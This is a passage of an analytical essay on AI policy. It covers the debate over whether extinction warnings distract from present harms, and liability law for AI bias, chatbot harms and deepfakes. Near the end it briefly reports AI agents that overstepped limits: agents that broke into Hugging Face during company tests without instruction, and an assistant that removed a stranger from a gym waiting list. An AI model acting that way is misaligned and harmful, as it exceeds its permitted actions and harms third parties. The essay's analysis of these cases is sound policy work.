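Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made the best-known version of this argument in 2023, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They think companies' reports about existential risk misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios. The real harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by software that manages workers, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. Much of this is algorithmic bias, in which an automated system treats a group of people systematically worse. They also worry about misinformation,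 which is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone means to deceive, and about harm to the poorly paid workers who label disturbing material so that chatbots won't produce it.

Later versions of the argument add environmental harm. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender telling the BBC that companies want people to look away from "the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation". A Los Angeles Times column, *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), mentions data centres and job losses. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports that Timnit Gebru, who wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper with Bender and others, told CNN that talk of future machines and rivalry between countries draws attention away from discrimination and concentrated power.

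Claims that warnings of extinction distract from present harms concern public attention, research money, lawmakers' time and companies' influence, and each needs different evidence. A newspaper reader can worry about both extinction and present harms, but money a foundation spends on one is no longer available for the other.

Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms depends on what would have happened without the warnings. Suppose spending on work against AI bias rose from $10 million a year to $15 million while people were warning of extinction. The warnings would still have been a distraction if spending would otherwise have reached $20 million.

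### The argument step by step

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies frame the debate around the future, and leads politicians to propose laws about future AI. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

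For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a better explanation for this and may also have caused the warnings. Executives are prominent in the debate, but executives have long been prominent in debates about tobacco and energy too, where they usually played down the dangers. Companies also react to present harms that embarrass them. In February 2024, Google took its Gemini image generator offline because it produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures.

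Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, and that worry about extinction may even increase attention to other risks. But they accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about today's models might pay to remove bias and toxic text from training data, which might do nothing to reduce existential risk.

They are right that critics have mostly asserted, without evidence, that extinction warnings distract from present harms. But they haven't shown that the warnings don't distract. Most of their own examples show only that work on present harms has continued, and there might have been more of it without the warnings. An experiment can test this better because it compares people who have read the warnings with similar people who haven't.

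### What 10,800 people thought after reading the headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported three such experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. All were volunteers from the online platform Prolific, and the samples were balanced for gender and ideology.

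Each participant was assigned to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about existential risks, one about immediate harms and one about AI's benefits. The control group read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

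The table gives the effects of reading the existential-risk headlines. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few will look significant by luck, so the last column gives P values adjusted for the number of tests. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
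| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
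| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made participants somewhat more worried about existential harm. They did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harm and, if anything, most of the changes were increases. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

The fall of 0.42 in the second study only just missed statistical significance, but it didn't reappear in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. By a rough calculation, the third study's results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. So a small distracting effect is possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

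Participants also rated the impact of existential and immediate harms about the same, which is odd if they were picturing the end of humanity. Perhaps both ratings were near the top of the scale. Either way, I would not rely heavily on the impact ratings.

A larger limitation is that people can rate every problem as more worrying at once, whereas spending more of a budget on one problem leaves less for the others. Five headlines are also very different from years of coverage, and the experiments took place more than two years before the wave of warnings in autumn 2026. Above all, the participants weren't legislators, editors or heads of foundations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term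 risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

### What the news covers

Existential risks take up little of the news about AI, which suggests that warnings of extinction aren't crowding out other subjects. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined coverage in 27 countries and found that the share dealing with existential risks was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 per cent. In North America it was 6.7 per cent, compared with 50.9 per cent for risks to society and 32.9 per cent for legal matters and rights. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists gave misinformation more prominence than academic papers on AI risk did.

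These studies came out before Coxon's resignation, and the share has probably risen since. The Los Angeles Times column complained that almost every news website and cable show had covered the story. Counting articles also doesn't measure their prominence, and one frightening front page may influence a minister more than fifty reports about biased software.

Specialists don't seem fixated on extinction either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts picked the three of 24 risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power and then disinformation, at 22.1 per cent. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so even the leading worries were far from dominant. However, asking only about 2025 to 2030 favours present harms over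 distant ones.

### Research money

The evidence on money is much weaker. Marcus says that people who warn of doom have raised "perhaps close to (if not over) a billion dollars", but he gives no source, and a total wouldn't show where the money would otherwise have gone. Open Philanthropy, for example, has also spent heavily on global health and farm animal welfare. If it hadn't funded work on AI risk, it might have bought more malaria nets rather than paid for audits of AI bias.

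Present concerns still receive funding. In October 2025 ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme that covers subjects such as jobs, education and democracy. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that concern about extinction dominates philanthropy, although the foundations might have given more without the warnings.

The law may influence which risks companies address more than public debate does. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that developers tend to prioritise risks that regulations cover, such as discrimination and hate speech, because breaking the rules can bring fines or suspension. It mainly criticises developers for overlooking addiction and the loss of skills. These are also present harms, so attention to one present harm can distract from another.

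Governments provide the clearest example of a trade-off. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change supports Gebru's complaint about security more than the complaint about extinction, since the institute's new priorities included fraud and child sexual abuse as well as weapons. In the United States, the Trump administration's July 2025 action plan recommended removing references to misinformation and diversity from the government's guide to managing AI risk, for reasons that had little to do with fear of extinction.

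### Lawmakers' time

Lawmakers who have regulated frontier models have mostly addressed present harms too, which would be less likely if warnings of extinction had taken up their time. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers both. In 2025, California passed a law on frontier models and, in the same session, rules for companion chatbots. New York also passed laws of both kinds that year. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised models. The best evidence that present harms have been neglected is that the EU has since delayed its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, while its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in 2025. But the European Commission justified the delay mainly by citing unfinished technical standards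 and the burden on business. This record can't show whether lawmakers would have done more about present harms without the warnings.

### What companies gain

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives found a new method, talking about dangers that don't exist yet. He points out that in September 2023 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction, praised the industry's voluntary rules moments later, and within months pushed to weaken the AI Act.

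The timing is suggestive, but Kayser-Bril has no evidence comparable to the internal documents behind the case against the tobacco companies. He thinks executives probably noticed that the story worked rather than planning it together. The AI Act also faced pressure from France, Germany and Italy, which in late 2023 wanted lighter rules for the most powerful models, partly to help European companies compete.

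O'Shaughnessy (2023) gives more concrete evidence of distraction in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*. The voluntary commitments that American companies made to the White House in 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they did not cover the products the companies were already selling. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress that his proposal for licences was "not for what these models are capable of today". O'Shaughnessy also worries that if governments treat AI as a matter of national security, they will discuss it without civil rights groups present.

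This shows companies steering regulation towards the future, but not that they needed fear of extinction to do it, since companies in most industries prefer rules that don't affect their current products. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the California bill that Newsom vetoed, although a company trying to divert regulators towards future catastrophes had some reason to welcome it. Perhaps they wanted regulators to discuss those catastrophes without making rules about them. ITWeb makes the more modest claim that companies can shape regulation by influencing which risks get attention, even if they don't write the rules. That seems likely, but it's very hard to measure.

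Marcus thinks the warnings also make the companies richer, because investors take them as proof of a powerful product. The Los Angeles Times column calls this "doom-bragging" and suggests it as one reason why a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale mentions "existential risks to humanity". The column also suggests that the company wanted to distract investors from its finances. Its remaining explanation, ordinary prudence, seems better. A company that left out a danger its own chief executive talks about could expect lawsuits. And if Anthropic wanted to hide its losses, it would be strange to report an operating loss of more than $8 billion in the same prospectus.

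In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who co-founded the company Adaption, worries instead that if a few large companies agree to slow down, they also get to decide who else may build advanced AI. Her company could lose from such an agreement, but that doesn't make her wrong.

### The opposite complaint

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. By this argument, thinking extinction unlikely isn't enough reason to stop discussing it.

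Price's principle is sound but incomplete. It doesn't determine how much to spend. It also needs a way to exclude disasters that anyone could make up, and Defector's joke about blogs and the planets relies on the lack of one.

The history of the AI Act gives the complaint some support. The Commission's 2021 proposal concentrated on particular uses of AI and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared the next year, lawmakers had to add those rules, and they were able to only because they were still negotiating the law. But the evidence that attention to bias caused the omission is no better than the evidence that talk of extinction caused neglect of bias. In 2021, few legislators expected general-purpose models to matter so soon.

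*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that one worry about AI usually strengthens others. In Hoes and Gilardi's first study, concern about immediate harm rose, which fits this claim, although the effect was weaker in their third. Many policies could also plausibly address both present harms and catastrophic risks. ITWeb is sceptical of superintelligence, yet it calls for independent testing, incident reporting and clear authority to halt a launch, all of which someone who fears losing control of AI would also want. Other measures address only present harms, such as checking a hiring system for bias, or only catastrophic risks, such as testing a model for knowledge of bioweapons. Governments have to divide money and staff between these measures, even if the public can worry about both kinds of harm at once.

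## How the law treats bias and misinformation from AI

If AI is a tool, the obvious way to regulate it is with rules on uses, meaning laws that apply based on what people use a system for, such as hiring or lending. Whoever chose to use the system can then be held responsible for the result. This approach fits Mueller's view of AI as a set of applications, and it often works well.

In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's real policy didn't allow this. When Moffatt went to a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for its website, including the chatbot, and in 2024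 ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$800.

### Whether software is a product

Moffatt was a customer with a small, clear loss, but someone injured by software may have no contract with its maker. They can sue for negligence, but they have to prove that somebody was careless. Product liability is harder on manufacturers, because the injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect hurt them. Courts developed this doctrine for things like cars and water heaters, and lawyers have argued for decades about whether it covers software.

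The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends the definition of a product to software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary. It covers stand-alone programs, online services and AI systems, according to Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* lists component makers, importers and providers of related services among the businesses covered, in addition to the company whose name is on the product.

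Suppose an AI controller lets the pressure in a boiler rise until it explodes. If a defect seems likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one, so the owner doesn't have to find the fault among the controller's parameters. The maker can't avoid liability by saying that the controller learned to do something nobody expected, because the directive's introductory text makes companies liable for harm from products they designed to be capable of unexpected behaviour. Companies have a defence if the science of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence.

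The directive does much less about bias and misinformation. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Discrimination alone doesn't trigger liability, and information doesn't count as a product. In a 2021 case under the old directive, the EU's highest court considered a newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. The court held that the advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Courts will have to decide whether giving the same advice would make a chatbot defective.

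American courts still disagree about whether electronic data is a product for the purposes of strict liability. Under the majority rule, as Jamie Lanphear (2025) describes it, it isn't. The best-known challenge to that rule was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations, some of them sexual, with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants replied that the app was a service and that its users had a constitutional right to receive its output, as they would any other speech.

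In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway treated the Character A.I. app as a product where Garcia complained about its design, such as the lack of age checks or the characters' human mannerisms, but not where she complained about the ideas it expressed. Conway also wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, because the defendants hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify.

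The judge was deciding only whether the suit could go ahead, and no higher court resolved the point. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026. The court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the filings disclosed no terms and contained no admission of liability. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, points out that the settlement leaves open whether a chatbot is a product, whether its output is protected speech, and how to prove that it caused a suicide, which usually has many causes.

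FIRE (2025), a free-speech organisation, warned in a brief for the case that if the constitution doesn't protect AI output, governments will have almost unlimited power over what AI systems may tell people. Writing for AEI, Calvert compared chatbots to video games, which the Supreme Court has protected because they communicate ideas through characters and dialogue. The worry about censorship is sound, because a law that stopped chatbots from criticising the president would attack their users' freedom whether or not a machine can speak. But a right to read a chatbot's output doesn't have to protect every decision a company made in building the chatbot.

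A California case against Meta and YouTube relied on this distinction between design and content. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that a jury found both companies liable for harm to a child. In June 2026 the judge let the verdict stand because there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed her regardless of the content. Meta expects to win on appeal. The distinction will be harder to draw for chatbots. An age check is clearly part of the design. A tendency to agree with whatever a distressed user writes also comes from how the company trained the model, but it appears only in the model's words.

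Other courts are being asked to hold OpenAI liable for harm linked to ChatGPT. Reason's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes a group of suits in San Francisco, several of them over suicides, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that families were still waiting for an answer in December. In Florida, survivors and victims' families from a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University are also suing, and allege that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Emily Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the law doesn't make a chatbot liable when a criminal misuses true information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product. Capriel's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (2026) reports one widow's argument to the court that the company can't use free speech as a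 defense. Mathur-Ashton's *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (2026) reports that in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended suits too.

Congress could settle whether AI systems are products by passing the AI LEAD Act. The bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would classify them as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office.

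### Why AI should face rules that bad code does not

The EU directive treats AI and ordinary programs alike. Konstantine Arkoudas thinks lawmakers should do roughly that in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, where he asks why AI regulation attracts so much attention when errors in conventional software have done far more damage.

The British Post Office scandal is a good example of harm from ordinary software with no machine learning in it. From 1999 the Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, whose faults produced false shortfalls in branch accounts. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post offices, many of them for theft or false accounting. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't.

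Arkoudas argues that nobody regulates software as such, and that nobody should, because a student's tic-tac-toe program has nothing in common with the program that runs a reactor. Instead, aviation authorities regulate the software in aircraft, and medical regulators oversee the software in medical devices. Similarly, governments punish stabbings rather than restrict knife production. He wants lawmakers to start from a particular harm and ask what would prevent it, and at what cost. In his view, none of AI's supposedly special features justifies going further. Blockchain was also new, and the internet also grew very fast under deliberately light rules. He thinks AI's reliance on past data lets people examine its decisions more closely than they could examine a person's.

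Discrimination law already covers bias from a computer program, just as it covers a prejudiced manager or an unfair written test. A model can also be easier to scrutinize than a manager, because an auditor can give it the same CV a thousand times and change only the name. But the auditor needs access to the model, which an applicant who suspects discrimination doesn't have. Experts who examined Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting software, could eventually point to specific bugs. A trained model may have no faulty line to find, so the evidence has to come from records of its decisions. That is a reason to require testing and record-keeping for any system whose decisions people can't trace, whether or not it is called AI.

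Arkoudas also dismisses the EU's AI Act because it sorts all AI systems into general levels of risk. This criticism is only partly fair. The same duties apply to all high-risk uses, but most of the high-risk category is a list of specific uses, such as marking exams and sorting job applications. His approach is harder to apply to a model that can help with many tasks, some of them dangerous, because no single industry's regulator is responsible for it. This is the usual argument for separate rules on frontier models.

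### Discrimination that nobody wrote down

An investigator can find a rule that rejects women if a programmer wrote it into the code, but a trained model can have the same effect without containing any such rule. Suppose a company trains a model on ten years of its managers' hiring decisions. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its scores match those decisions, so if the managers favoured young men, the model will learn to score young men higher.

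Deleting age and sex from the data may not prevent bias. Graduation dates, employment gaps and postcodes can act as proxies for the deleted details, as IBTimes UK's *Is AI Rejecting Your CV Because of Your Age or Race?* explains. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

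A general language model can also introduce bias from outside the company, even if the employer's own hiring record shows none. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington gave three language models real CVs and changed only the names. Across more than three million comparisons, the models favoured names associated with white people 85 per cent of the time.

As an example of how a proxy works, two groups each send in 100 job applications. The model has no data on who belongs to which group, but it has learned to reject anyone with a long gap between jobs.

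| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Rejected because of a long gap | 40 | 70 |
| Passed to the next stage | 60 | 30 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 30% |

The model treats people with identical CVs the same, but members of group B are half as likely to be selected, so the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher is 0.5. Under a guideline that American federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) is generally evidence of adverse impact.

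This is only a rule of thumb. If each group had sent in ten applications and the model had passed six from one group and three from the other, the ratio would still be 0.5, but the difference could easily be chance. The ratio can also miss a large disparity. A tool that passes 98 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another has a ratio of 0.92, which easily satisfies the rule, even though the tool rejects people in the second group five times as often.

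A low ratio doesn't prove that an employer broke the law either. American law allows claims of disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended it. In a typical case, the employer can defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business, but the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory method would have worked as well. In the example, a lot depends on whether people with career gaps do the job worse or past managers merely disliked them.

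### Suing the company that made the tool

*Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether the supplier of such a tool can be liable as well as the employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's recruitment software. He says every employer rejected him, often within hours and sometimes overnight.

Workday denies discriminating. It says that its customers make the hiring decisions and that its technology looks only at qualifications, not at traits such as race or age. The second point doesn't settle the matter, as the example above shows, since the model there looked only at employment history. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate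 impact.

Lin's 2024 ruling on Workday is relevant to the view that AI is a tool. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. According to the complaint, its software did more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way", because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. A company that sells spreadsheets doesn't become a recruiter when a customer uses one to sort applicants. Lin's test therefore depends on how much of the decision the employer has handed over, whether or not the product is called software.

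Mobley has continued to win procedural rulings. In June 2026 the judge allowed claims under California law and disability claims to proceed (Hill, 2026, *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit*). In July she refused to let Workday appeal an age discrimination ruling early (Morse, 2026, *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit*).

The plaintiffs have since asked to sue on behalf of a class of applicants that could run to millions. They argue that Workday used the same screening technology for all its customers, so a court can decide once for everybody whether it discriminates. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* suggests that this may be the most important stage of the case. An obvious weakness in the argument is that employers set the tools up differently and some don't use the AI features at all. Even so, biased software could affect far more people than a biased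 manager hiring for one office, since Workday handled almost a million applications a day in 2024.

No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate. Mobley sent his first applications years ago, and most rejected applicants never learn that a program scored them or how it scored other people. Existing law can apply to biased AI, but enforcing it is slow and takes a very determined plaintiff.

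### Duties before anyone sues

The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent the harm instead. Companies that supply AI for high-risk uses such as hiring, lending and education will have to examine their training data for bias, document how the system works, make it keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers that use such a system will have to tell workers about it and assign competent staff to oversee it. A company that breaks these rules could be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

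But the EU has postponed the duties for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as lifts and toys to 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, a European applicant who suspects bias depends mainly on older discrimination and data-protection law.

Colorado has retreated further. In 2024 it passed the first broad American law of this kind, which required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Legislators then delayed its start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the federal Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. In May the legislature replaced it with a narrower one that starts in January 2027 and drops the general duty of care. Companies will mainly have to tell people when they use automated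 systems in such decisions, explain unfavourable results, and let people correct wrong data and ask for human review.

An explanation helps a person the system has mistaken for someone else. It helps a member of group B in the example much less, because "you had a long gap between jobs" is accurate but gives her no information about the other 199 applicants.

The Trump administration has been pushing against such laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He singled out Colorado's law in the order, arguing that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. A presidential order can't override a state law without action by Congress or a court. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium on state regulation of AI. Trump also ordered federal agencies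 that year to stop relying on disparate impact where they could. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still use the theory, because Congress wrote it into employment law.

The argument about false results would hold if people with career gaps really did worse at the job. A model that ignored the gaps would then predict performance less well, and the law would be trading accuracy for equality. But a model that learns from past hiring decisions predicts whom the managers would have chosen. If those managers were prejudiced, correcting the bias makes the model better at finding good workers. Nobody can tell which case applies without data on how an employer's hires performed, and the employer has no such data on the people it rejected.

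New York City's experience suggests that even a modest rule on how AI is used can fail if companies decide for themselves whether it applies. Since 2023, the city has required employers to publish a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, but only for tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. When researchers led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers, they found audits from only 18. Some of the others presumably didn't use such tools, but outsiders couldn't tell which.

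### How much AI misinformation matters

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found no sign that viral AI-generated content changed the result of the British, French or European Parliament elections in 2024. They identified 27 such items, 16 of them in Britain. Many commentators had expected deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people, to mislead voters on a huge scale that year. Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world and judged that half weren't meant to deceive anyone. Most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around the major elections of 2024.

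These studies cover only material researchers could see, which excludes private messages, and no study of this kind could detect a shift of a fraction of a percentage point in a close race. Still, they make it unlikely that deepfakes had large effects. A more recent case is consistent with this. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63 per cent of the vote.

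Conversation may change minds more effectively than fake video. About two months before the 2024 American election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a language model that argued for one of the candidates. The model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points.

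Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, some of them at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, ran a much larger set of experiments, published in *Science* in 2025. Almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The most effective instruction was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence, but many of the added claims were wrong. The researchers estimated that a model with every persuasive advantage would shift opinions by about 16 points, and that around 30 per cent of its factual claims would be inaccurate.

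In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results are hard to reconcile with the broad claim that AI will be no better than skilled people at persuasion. But they don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was only about persuading people to act against their own interests.

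The election studies and the experiments can both be right, because a chatbot can only persuade people who talk to it. Participants in the experiments had agreed to a political conversation, usually for money. If 2 per cent of voters had such a conversation and each moved by four points, the average voter would move by 0.08 of a point. Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter by chatbot costs a campaign $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people's attention, compared with about $100 by conventional methods.

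If most people already asked the same few chatbots about politics, a company that runs one of them could shift opinions slightly across a whole country without paying to reach people, and users might never notice. The company might be able to do this without making any false statements, in which case laws against misinformation wouldn't apply.

### Labels, deepfakes and free speech

The most common legal response is to require labels. Under the EU's AI Act, people must be able to tell when they are dealing with a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with lighter rules for art and satire. Developers must also mark AI output in a form that software can detect. These duties began in August 2026, although systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the markings. China has required both visible and hidden labels since September 2025.

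Labels on AI-generated content cost little and leave people free to publish what they like, but it is less clear whether they help. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that an "AI-generated" label made people trust a headline slightly less, even when the headline was true. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans persuasive messages on public policy and told some of them that an AI was the author. Most of those people believed it, but the messages changed their minds as much as they changed everyone else's. Readers mostly want to know whether a message is true, and a label shows only how it was made. The people most intent on deceiving will also leave the label off.

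Laws against particular deepfakes go further. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fake ones, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. An EU ban on AI systems for making these images applies from December 2026. These laws protect identifiable victims and apply only when the person hasn't consented, so courts don't have to decide which political claims are true. Critics of the American law fear that platforms will delete lawful pictures too, because deleting a picture is quicker than checking whether it is lawful.

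Election deepfakes are much harder to ban in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in 2012 that even a deliberate lie about winning a military medal can be protected speech. In 2024 California prohibited materially deceptive election deepfakes, and allowed parody only with a label as large as the biggest text on the screen. Christopher Kohls, who had made a spoof advertisement imitating Kamala Harris's voice, showed that the label would fill his video. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in 2025. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such content, because a federal statute protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

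Older laws on conduct have held up better. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steven Kramer, the political consultant responsible, $6 million under existing rules against disguising the source of a call. But a jury acquitted Kramer of the state's criminal charges in 2025, even though he was known to be behind the calls and it was clear who the victims were.

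### When the person behind the tool is hard to find

Kramer's case fits the tool view because he decided what the fake Biden would say, but often nobody decides what an AI will say. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in a Georgia court in 2025. The journalist hadn't believed the story, ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, and Walters couldn't show that OpenAI had been at fault. The result seems reasonable on those facts. But liability for defamation usually depends on what a publisher knew or should have checked, and nobody at OpenAI had seen the false claim before the journalist did. If a general warning is always enough to avoid liability, a person may have no remedy when a chatbot ruins their reputation.

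Responsibility also becomes harder to assign as more companies become involved. One firm may train a language model, another build a recruiting product on it, and an employer choose the settings. The employer can't inspect the model, the model's developer doesn't know who is applying for the job, and the company that built the product can blame both. Lawmakers can deal with this by deciding in advance what each company is responsible for. The AI Act divides duties between suppliers and users, and the Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim the full amount from any one of the businesses liable for the same damage, which can then settle with the others how to divide the payment.

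When an AI agent causes harm, even its user may not have chosen the harmful act. The man who wanted a place in a gym class didn't ask his assistant to remove somebody else from the waiting list. California law treats AI as a tool in such cases. Since January 2026, it has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming as a defense in civil suits that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out Air Canada's argument, though the injured person still has to prove the rest of her case.

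Criminal law is harder to adapt because serious crimes usually require intent. If an OpenAI employee had told the agents to break into Hugging Face, prosecutors would have had an obvious suspect. Since nobody did, they would have to look for recklessness in how the company ran its tests, which is a different and often lesser offence, and not always a crime.

Civil liability doesn't require a guilty mind, and it gives companies a reason to be careful as long as they can pay for the damage. A company worth a trillion dollars could compensate Hugging Face, but not the victims of a pandemic that cost the world twenty trillion. Even if they could prove where the pathogen came from, the company could lose only a twentieth of that amount, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it less reason to be careful than the harm warrants.

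## Rules for the most capable models, and where to draw the line

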